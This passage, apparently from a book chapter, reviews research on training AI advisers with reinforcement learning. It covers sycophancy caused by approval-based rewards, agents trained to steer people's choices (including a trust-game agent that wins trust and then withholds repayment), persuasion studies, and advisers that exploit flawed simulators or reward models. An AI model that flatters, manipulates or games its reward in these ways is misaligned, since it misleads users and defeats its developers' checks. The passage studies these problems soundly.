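Here r is the reward for an answer and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the original model agrees with the driver about the market 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. The trained model then agrees 54% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 2.

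The effect is smaller when the original model is more certain. If it agreed only 1% of the time because it had clear information that the market was closed, the same training with β at 2 would raise that to about 7%. This kind of training changes a model's answers most when the answer is uncertain, which is also when people tend to ask for advice.

Mild training is enough to increase sycophancy if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than corrections. Strong training can increase it even when corrections receive higher rewards on average, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues report that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

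In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become so flattering that people couldn't rely on it. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts that attribute such failures to overweighting short-term signals of preference. According to Chandna and colleagues, the known cases in commercial systems came from training on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. The distinction matters because a user who asks whether his own plan is good has a stake in hearing yes, unlike an annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

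The problem persists in newer models. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how often it agreed with users' opinions on one set of questions. They also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy when challenged |
|---|---|---|
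| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one, and another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so training on these ratings would steer a model away from behaving like it. But the sycophantic versions scored no better than the model without instructions, so extra flattery may stop raising ratings at some point. Some of the accuracy-first version's low ratings may also reflect its tone, since it was instructed to point out flaws in people's reasoning.

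### What flattery does to people's judgement

Participants in that study changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, and the quality of their emails did not differ significantly. But the accurate version made people more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than the model without instructions did. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects.

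Experiments on more personal questions have found clearer harm. Naveed and Fain describe work by Cheng and colleagues in which people discussed their personal conflicts with AI. Sycophantic AI made them more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people nevertheless preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. The effect may have been clearer in these experiments because someone in a quarrel has more reason to want agreement than someone discussing a four-day working week, and because the AI gets only one side of the story.

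*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

Those ratings are the same kind of signal that RLHF uses. If users rate an answer highly because it made them surer of themselves, collecting more ratings won't correct the bias. Developers also can't count on users to report sycophancy, because people are unlikely to notice it when it happens, according to research reviewed in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026).

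### Agents trained to steer people

In RLHF, misleading advice is a side effect of rewarding approval. Researchers have also trained agents with the explicit aim of getting people to make particular choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

1. Record people playing a game normally, and train a network to predict their next choice.
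2. Train an RL agent to control the game for this simulated player, with a reward for getting it to behave as the researchers want.
3. Let the trained agent control the game for new people.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice had won. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would win. It had to give each square exactly 25 wins over the whole game, so neither was better. The agent was rewarded when players chose a target square that the researchers had picked in advance.

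The 157 people who played against the agent chose the target square 70% of the time. The agent gave the target square its wins when the player was likely to choose it, and gave the other square its wins when the player was unlikely to choose that one. If a player tended to return to the target after one disappointing try of the other square, the agent waited for that return before it used up one of the other square's wins.

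These methods depended on an accurate model of human choice. When the researchers trained an agent against a simple learning algorithm and then tested it on the simulated human player, the player chose the agent's target option only 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected without steering.

The other games gave the agent different means of control. In one, a test of attention, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The agent raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 just by changing when the rare symbols appeared.

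Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train two agents for a trust game. A player could send the agent money, which tripled on the way, and the agent decided how much to return. One agent, trained to maximise its own earnings, returned a lot at first to win trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The other, trained to make the final earnings equal, narrowed the earnings gap between the players. The reward therefore determined whether an agent's influence served the players.

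These agents controlled the experiences from which people learned what to do, in games with few options and simple feedback, but none of them gave advice. An adviser with a long-term client has some of the same control, because it chooses which options to mention and when. If the taxi adviser recommended the hotel only on quiet evenings, the driver would learn that the hotel was a bad place to wait.

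### Persuasion in conversation

Language models can now persuade people more effectively than human experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

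| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best and had done about eight hours of paid research. The AI stayed ahead even after they received further coaching, which included practice against it. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did.

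In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations.

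Hackenburg and colleagues prompted existing models to persuade rather than training them to do it, but their results suggest what training on persuasion would reward. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). Reinforcement learning that rewarded changes of opinion would therefore clearly favor making more claims, and would favor checking them much less. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't vary the accuracy of claims independently of their number.

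### Influence that is not misleading

Approval does reward good advice. In the worked example, a right answer always earns 0.9, while a wrong one earns that much only if raters miss the error. As long as raters detect some errors, making the model more accurate raises its reward. People also prefer clear answers, which are usually easier to check. Chandna and colleagues achieved 72% accuracy with a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, so training for approval made the model more accurate once it could read the story.

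Persuasive advice can also be right. If the station is the better choice, a driver who refuses to leave the hotel loses 11 points, so an adviser that persuades him to go helps him. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt them. The size of the persuasive effect doesn't show which of these happened. In their own study, some models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models' claims were far less accurate.

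Advice influences a person when it changes what they believe or do. That influence is misleading when it leaves them with a false belief that matters to the decision. An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. In the game with two squares, every smiling face was a real win, but the pattern of wins gave players the wrong idea of which square was better. Advice can also mislead without anyone intending it, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, who never set out to train a deceptive model.

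When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether persuasion is misleading by counting separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Policy proposals have no known right answer, so researchers can't tell from a change in agreement whether the persuasion was misleading, but they can still check the claims used to persuade people.

When nobody can mark advice right or wrong, it still helps to ask, as with adjusted advice earlier, whether it would work if the person knew how the adviser had chosen it. A player who learned that the agent was hiding wins would try the other square more often, but a driver who went to the station because of a real train would still go after learning that the adviser had picked the most persuasive true reason.

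But telling people about the influence may not be enough to protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked with a chatbot about real conflicts in their lives. Some saw a label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those people trusted it less and thought it less objective, but the label did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they believed they were or how willing they were to make peace.

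## Can an adviser be trained to improve people's decisions?

Warning people about a flattering chatbot does little to protect them, so developers may do better to change what they reward in training. They can let the person act on the advice and base the reward on what happens next, rather than on how the answer looks to a reader. For example, the reward could be based on the taxi driver's rating after his shift or on his earnings.

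Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and people would suffer from bad advice while the adviser was still learning. Researchers have therefore trained advisers on simulated people, simulated outcomes or both, and used real people to supply data or test the trained advisers.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

*RLHS* trains a shop's chatbot in this way. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, for example, and would like the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot has a table of features for three models, but the customer has to ask about them. Each piece of training data takes four steps:

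1. The customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of the three televisions, or none.
3. A *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action, simulates what follows. The customer may discover that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.

Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answers customers preferred. The study's ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3, so customers judge the service before they know what they have bought.

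A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the world. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. No person rated anything in either version, so the "RLHF" version was also trained on AI feedback.

When customers rate the chatbot before their television arrives, it can earn more reward by making them expect a good one. Simulating the delivery before the rating removes this advantage, because what arrives depends on what the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described it. The researchers can keep the chatbot's description from affecting the simulated delivery by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

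A score called true utility measured the real benefit to customers. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the customer's requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer requires an 8K television and the only two available cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

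Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. At least 71% of its simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable, and on average they would have been better off buying nothing. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18, so customers were on average slightly better off than if they had bought nothing.

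### How much hindsight is enough?

Those results come from *partial hindsight*, in which customers learn only about the item they bought. With full, or "oracle", hindsight, they get complete information. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, but some bad advice goes unnoticed.

In one failed case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $950 model and wrongly said it was the only one that met the requirement. Afterwards, the customer would have seen that the racks were adjustable, as promised, but would have needed full hindsight to learn that the cheaper model had them too.

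Hindsight also has to cover enough time. A driver who rated the adviser after twenty minutes would mark down the trip to the station, because the two fares from the train come later. *RLHS* includes a proof that looking only N steps ahead can distort the difference in value between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With the taxi's rewards of −1 to 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 80 points after two steps and half a point after fifty. This is a worst case, but it shows that a rating given too early can still favour the wrong advice.

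### What happened with real shoppers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. They used ten shopping scenarios, each with ten people per chatbot. Participants received a requirement, chose what to ask about, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the item or return it.

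| Average result | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that asked for ratings at the end of each chat would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, but the later differences were large and statistically significant. However, the purchases were imaginary, and people in the same scenario read answers from the same prepared set, so the test covers ten shopping problems rather than 200 independent ones.

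The study had no group using the original, untrained chatbot, so the human results show that the chatbot given hindsight training was better than the one trained on immediate ratings, but not whether it was better than the original. In the simulations, true utility rose during hindsight training and fell during training on immediate ratings.

The researchers trained these two chatbots with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model from recorded comparisons without a separate reward model or trial and error. The human study therefore supports changing the feedback, but it did not test this with RL. The evidence that changing the feedback works with RL comes from simulated customers.

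### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Another approach uses real outcomes and simulates only the person. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short Reddit post. The human posts predated ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote a version of each. Every post came with a list of features to look for, such as informal language, but no verdict on who wrote it.

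The training had three stages:

1. **Record decisions.** Three leading language models wrote the hints, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. **Build a simulator.** A language model, Qwen 3.6, turns each post and its hints into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small networks use these to predict how likely a person is to answer "AI", and the simulator averages their predictions.
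3. **Train the adviser.** Another copy of Qwen writes eight sets of hints for each new post. RL makes it more likely to write hints like those that score above the average of the eight.

The score for a set of hints is

r = max(1 + ln q, −5)

where q is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person who reads the hints will answer correctly. Raising q from 10% to 50% adds 1.61 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds only 0.59. The reward therefore puts more weight on avoiding hints that badly mislead people than on improving hints that already work. Smaller penalties discourage long hints and large departures from the original model.

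Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, but the adviser writes its hints from the post alone. This lets it work on new posts, unlike the policy for the exercise task, which needed to be told whether the AI was right.

On posts it had not been trained on, the simulator predicted 71.0% of people's decisions correctly. A simulator given only the posts predicted 60.8%, so the hints clearly affected what people decided. Shu and colleagues put the ceiling at 72.9%, the score from always predicting the majority answer for each post and its hints. That ceiling is too high, because each majority came from only about four people and includes the answers being predicted. If four people decided by tossing coins, predicting their majority answer would still be right 69% of the time. The simulator's 71.0% therefore looks surprisingly good.

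### Did new participants decide better?

The final experiment had 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 unseen posts. The four groups received hints from versions of Qwen trained with different rewards. The figures are estimates adjusted for post difficulty and differences between participants.

| What the reward was based on | All posts | AI posts | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
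| Simulator trained on people's decisions | 63.7% | 60.7% | 66.6% |
| Simulator trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 48.2% | 61.8% |
| Whether the adviser's own verdict was right | 54.6% | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Which hints an AI judge preferred | 51.0% | 44.3% | 57.6% |

Training on human decisions gave significantly better results than each of the alternatives. No group worked without hints, so the study did not measure how much the hints improved on people's unaided judgement. Group sizes also ranged from 119 to 230 people, which would almost never happen if people were randomly assigned with equal odds. Unequal odds would be harmless, but if more people dropped out of some groups before answering, the people who remained may not be comparable across groups.

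People could have scored much higher by following a good recommendation. The version of the AI trained on its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time in testing, 22 points above the best group of participants. Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts because they wanted people to examine the text and make up their own minds.

The hints may also have indirectly revealed a verdict. In the original data, people identified 65.3% of AI posts when the hints used words suggestive of AI writing, such as "polished" or "balanced", and 37.3% when the hints used words suggestive of a human author. In its published examples, the trained adviser also used such wording, pointing to "carefully balanced disclaimers" in an AI post and "grammatical awkwardness" in a human one.

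Participants may therefore have learned to infer the adviser's opinion from the wording of its hints rather than to recognise AI writing. The reward is the same in either case. Researchers could test which happened by looking at posts where the wording of the hints points to the wrong author. People who were judging the text would often resist those hints, unlike people who were following the adviser.

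### Stated confidence and checkable answers

Two earlier projects also based the reward on what a reader could do with an answer. In the first, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to say how sure it was, so that people could make good forecasts from its text. Forecasts are *calibrated* if the things people give a 60% chance are true 60% of the time.

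The researchers first taught the model to express doubt. They had it answer the same question many times and used another language model to summarise the answers. If nine in ten answers named the same band, the summary could give that band 90% confidence. The researchers trained the model on these summaries, then used RL with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigned to the correct answer.

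On average, the model earns the most from this reward by stating its confidence honestly. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true and the reader adopts whatever probability the model states. Stating 60% earns −0.67 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.98 because of the heavy penalty when the claim is false. Stating 50% earns −0.69, so understating confidence also lowers the reward slightly.

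In tests with human readers, the model produced better-calibrated forecasts than one trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew. Without that instruction, a driver who knows the city would combine the adviser's 60% with his own opinion, and someone who distrusts chatbots might treat it as 40%. Shu and colleagues use a reward with the same logarithmic form, but their simulator learned from people who were free to disagree.

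The other project studied whether people can check an answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its written solutions harder to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate.

The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover is rewarded in some cases for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepts. Each round starts by training a verifier on examples from earlier rounds, so later verifiers have trained on more misleading solutions. Over the rounds, people also checked the solutions written for the first kind of reward more accurately and quickly.

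By the end, the model solved more problems than it had at the start, and people found its solutions just as easy to check. But it solved fewer than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding this loss by training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The reader would then see a proof of the answer rather than a record of how the first model found it.

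Both projects relied on questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

### When the simulation is wrong

All four methods train the adviser on a substitute for people, for their outcomes, or for both. RL reinforces whatever answers earn a high reward, including those that earn it only because the substitute is wrong.

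Suppose eight sets of hints would each lead people to the right answer 60% of the time, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 67% on average. Training will favour the hints that received it, although they are no better than the rest. If the simulator overrates the same kind of hint on many posts, the adviser will learn to give that kind of hint.

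Kirchner and colleagues demonstrated the problem by rewarding their model only for the verifier's score. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the model's answers were correct. Training the next verifier on these failures generally made it harder to exploit. However, people's ability to judge the solutions did not improve significantly over the rounds, though the researchers warn that this comparison came from a pilot with design flaws.

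Language models can be poor stand-ins for people when training an adviser, as Shu and colleagues' experiment shows. Asked to play a participant, Qwen judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for real people. The simulator trained on Qwen's decisions predicted them very well, but the resulting hints were much less useful to people, possibly because they suited a reader who could already recognise AI writing.

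This result doesn't carry over directly to *RLHS*, because its simulated shoppers may behave more like real ones. The researchers checked this in ten scenarios, each with 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. But with only ten scenarios, a simulated customer that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of matching it every time. The scenarios also came from the training data, whereas exploitation would appear in conversations with the finished chatbot.

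Simulated outcomes carry a different risk. *RLHS* argues that errors in the world model give the chatbot no reason to deceive, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. But the outcome does depend on what the customer chose. Suppose a world model for taxis uses an old timetable and always simulates a crowd at the station at eight. An adviser could then earn excellent ratings by sending every driver there, without saying anything that is false in the simulation.

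The shopping task hardly tests this, since the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier to check than an evening's fares are to forecast. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Researchers can limit exploitation by keeping the trained model close to the original, averaging several simulators and collecting new human decisions as the adviser changes. They can also measure exploitation by comparing the simulator's predictions with people's actual decisions. If a simulator predicts that people will be right 80% of the time with the finished adviser and they are right 64% of the time, the gap indicates how reliable its predictions are. Shu and colleagues report how people performed with the hints but not the simulator's prediction for the same hints.

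### Evidence from real users

The experiments with new participants are valuable because an adviser that had only learned to exploit its simulator would probably do badly in them. A stronger test would have people make decisions with their own money or time at stake. Researchers could randomly assign them to the original adviser, one trained on immediate ratings, one trained on outcomes, or no adviser, then follow them long enough to see how their decisions turn out.

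Random assignment matters because people rarely see the outcome of the option they rejected. In the *RLHS* experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect a good purchase the chatbot had talked them out of. Comparing whole randomly assigned groups, including people who ignored the advice or bought nothing, would reveal such losses even if no individual noticed them.

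As with the scouting robot, researchers would need to report results separately for right and wrong advice. If people benefit only because they follow the adviser more often, that benefit could disappear when conditions change and the adviser becomes less accurate.

### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

Even with more realistic outcomes, researchers must still decide what the adviser should aim for. In *RLHS*, the researchers chose the customer's requirement and defined true utility so that only price counts once an item meets that requirement. A customer who happily pays more for a television with a better picture therefore scores lower than one who buys the cheapest suitable set. The training reward is the customer's preference, as supplied by a language model. The researchers suggest adapting the simulation to individual users by asking about their preferences or learning from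 their behaviour.

Shu and colleagues count the two kinds of error equally. A teacher who uses such an adviser to check essays might consider a false accusation much worse than a missed case of AI writing. Shu and colleagues' mathematical framework allows different weights, but someone has to choose them, and students and teachers may disagree about what the weights should be.

The person receiving the advice may have no say in what the adviser is trained to achieve. A shop could use the same training with its own profit as the reward, which would reward the chatbot for recommending the $950 dishwasher. A taxi company might train the adviser to reduce passengers' waiting times, while the driver cares about his takings and getting home by ten. The advice can then shorten waiting times while the driver earns less or gets home later.

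## Do people learn from the advice or come to depend on it?

Whoever sets an adviser's reward also has to decide whether the driver should be able to manage without it. His earnings while he uses the adviser don't measure that ability, because if he follows every recommendation, he earns what its plan earns even if he has learned nothing about the city.

We can find out whether people have learned from advice by taking it away and testing them, first on the same task and then on a changed one. Suppose three drivers have followed an adviser's recommendation to go to the station every evening for a month. Then the adviser breaks down, and a week later the railway moves the evening train to another station, equally far away.

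| What the driver took from the advice | Points with advice | Without it, same station | Without it, new station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so he goes back to the hotel | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| "Go to the station" | 16 | 16 | −6 |
| "Find out where the next train arrives" | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Only the changed task separates the driver who memorised the advice from the one who understood it.

If a driver earns less when the advice stops, he may only be back where he started, so the fall doesn't prove that the advice did harm. To show harm or benefit, researchers need a comparison group that practised for as long without advice. The best players in the kitchen experiment went beyond their tips but never had to give them up. Researchers did remove the help in the exercise experiments, but found few differences in what people had learned.

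### Exact instructions and general rules

An adviser can name an exact action, such as "Exit at this stop and charge 60%", or give a general rule, such as "Charge enough to cover this segment and the next". Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's *Precise or Broad?* proposes a theory of how these two kinds of advice affect learning and tests it with people driving a simulated electric car.

In the theory, a person with advice chooses the best action with probability

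α + β · e

where e is the effort the person makes, α is how easy the advice is to carry out without thinking, and β is how much effort helps. Precise advice has the higher α and broad advice the higher β. Because effort pays off more with broad advice, people who receive it think harder.

Later the person faces a new task without advice and makes a new effort, e′. The probability of choosing the best action is now

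e′ · [λ + (1 − δ)² · α + (1 − δ) · β · e]

Here λ is what effort achieves without any earlier advice, and δ is how much the new task differs from the old one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Squaring 1 − δ makes it shrink faster, so a remembered action loses its value sooner than an understanding of the task does. With the values that Blaettchen and Sinchaisri use to illustrate the model, the formulas give these results:

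| Situation | After precise advice | After broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, same task (δ = 0) | 73% | 70% |
| No advice, partly different task (δ = 0.5) | 34% | 37% |
| No advice, completely different task (δ = 1) | 24.5% | 24.5% |

The model also predicts that, as tasks get longer, broad advice teaches more relative to precise advice. Someone who follows exact instructions sees only the situations along the best route, while someone who has to interpret a rule makes more mistakes and finds out what happens elsewhere. These predictions follow from the model's assumptions, so they need to be tested on people.

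Participants in the experiments drove along a highway and tried to arrive in as few minutes as possible. Each minute of driving used one percentage point of charge, and traffic added random delays. Leaving the highway to charge took 30 minutes plus charging time, charging slowed as the battery filled, and running out of charge added 300 minutes. Whether one stop or two is faster depends on the distances. A driver with an empty battery and two 20-minute stretches ahead needs 91 minutes to charge for both at once and 102 to stop twice. For two 30-minute stretches, one stop takes 144 minutes and two take 138.

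The researchers calculated the advice by dynamic programming rather than taking it from an RL agent. This method finds the best action in every situation by working backwards from the destination with full knowledge of the task. All participants got advice based on the same calculation, but the wording varied.

The first experiment had 90 participants, who drove three rounds with advice and then two without. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible time to 1 for the best. In the harder of two traffic conditions, people with precise advice scored 0.95 in their last advised round, and people with broad advice scored 0.65. When the advice stopped, the precise group stayed ahead on the same map. On a longer map the broad group scored higher, 0.70 to 0.62, but the difference was not statistically significant.

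The second experiment, with 400 participants, gave clearer results. The short-map scores without advice are from people who had seen no explanations.

| Round | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Without advice, same map but different traffic | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Without advice, unfamiliar longer map | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Precise advice helped most while people had it, and broad advice lasted better when conditions changed substantially but not completely. The advantage of broad advice on the changed map was significant (p = 0.015), but each group had only about 33 people. A third group received a more specific rule, to assume the worst traffic. They also had to work out the charge themselves, but their score of 0.76 was not significantly better than that of the group with precise advice.

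The results also fit the theory less well than the table suggests. Before the traffic changed, people drove two rounds without advice on the map they knew, a setting in which the theory predicts that precise advice works better. The published averages imply that the broad group scored about 0.90 in those rounds and the precise group about 0.77, which reverses the order found in the first experiment. The theory also does not specify the size of δ in advance. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri treat the move from five exits to seven as a moderate change in the first experiment, where people had driven the longer map once before, and as a very large change in the second. Since everyone received advice, neither experiment can show whether people would have learned more by practising alone.

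Explaining precise advice made up for much of its weakness. Some participants also read an explanation, for example that charging for two segments at once saves time because each exit adds 30 minutes. Over the three rounds without advice on the short map, the explanation raised the precise group's average from 0.75 to 0.87. The broad group's average fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.85, perhaps because its members had already worked out the reason. Explanations did not have this benefit on the unfamiliar map.

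### Telling obedience from learning

A driver who charges to 60% when told to may be following the advice, or he may have chosen 60% anyway. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri separate the two cases with *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

The method models each person's private reward as a weighted sum of seven considerations drawn from participants' comments in a pilot study. These include travel time, simplicity, the risk of running out of charge, and a preference for charging for two segments at once. It estimates the weights and how often each person simply obeys the advice.

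Rounds without advice reveal a person's weights, because there is no advice to follow. If someone's choices improve only when they have advice, the method attributes the improvement to compliance. The person has probably learned something if their weights shift towards good planning and stay there.

Across 549 participants and 3,666 drives, people complied much more with precise advice than with broad advice, although adding an explanation raised compliance with broad advice to about the level of precise advice without one. When the advice stopped, people who had received precise advice went back to making simple choices and worrying about the battery, while those who had received broad advice kept more of their interest in when to combine or split charges.

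The weights are an interpretation of people's choices. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a drive contained fewer than six decisions on average, and the method can find only the considerations the researchers listed. The analysis adds detail to the finding that broad advice lasted better, but it is not independent evidence for that finding because it uses the same drives.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

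AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that people don't have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers looked for a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they could find by comparing lines of play:

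1. Take a position and record the network's activity along the line AlphaZero prefers and along worse lines it considered.
2. Find a direction, using as few of the network's units as possible, along which the activity is at least as high at every step of the preferred line.
3. Collect other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a worse one. These serve as examples of the concept.
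4. Train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples. Keep the concept only if this version then does better on examples it hasn't seen.
5. Discard concepts that human games can account for as well as AlphaZero's games can.

In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps because the pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's position, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile.

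The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
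| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They had no help with the final puzzles and had not seen those positions before, so the improvement suggests that even the best players can learn from an RL agent.

The evidence that the concepts caused the grandmasters' improvement is weak, because no grandmaster studied anything else for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They did run such a comparison on a weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved more when trained on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The causal claim is therefore much stronger for the network than for the grandmasters. The same test with people would give some players AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts.

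### Go after AlphaGo

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Go, the board game in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to judge their quality. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

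Professionals play their games without a program's help, so the improvement reflects what they could do unaided. But the improvement doesn't show how well they understood their moves, because a player who memorised a program's opening would score well for quality, and the first player to use it would also score well for novelty.

The study compares periods of history and has no comparison group of similar players without access to the programs, so other changes in training or competition could have contributed to the improvement. Shin and colleagues therefore write that the programs "may have" prompted players to explore and so improved their decisions.

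### When help leaves people worse off

A randomised experiment in a school suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The first two researchers also ran the kitchen study. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without notes, books or AI. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems.

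The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use either GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor's prompt also contained the correct solution and advice from teachers on common mistakes. The score for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that tool.

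| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base as well | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor as well | 0.65 | 0.32 |

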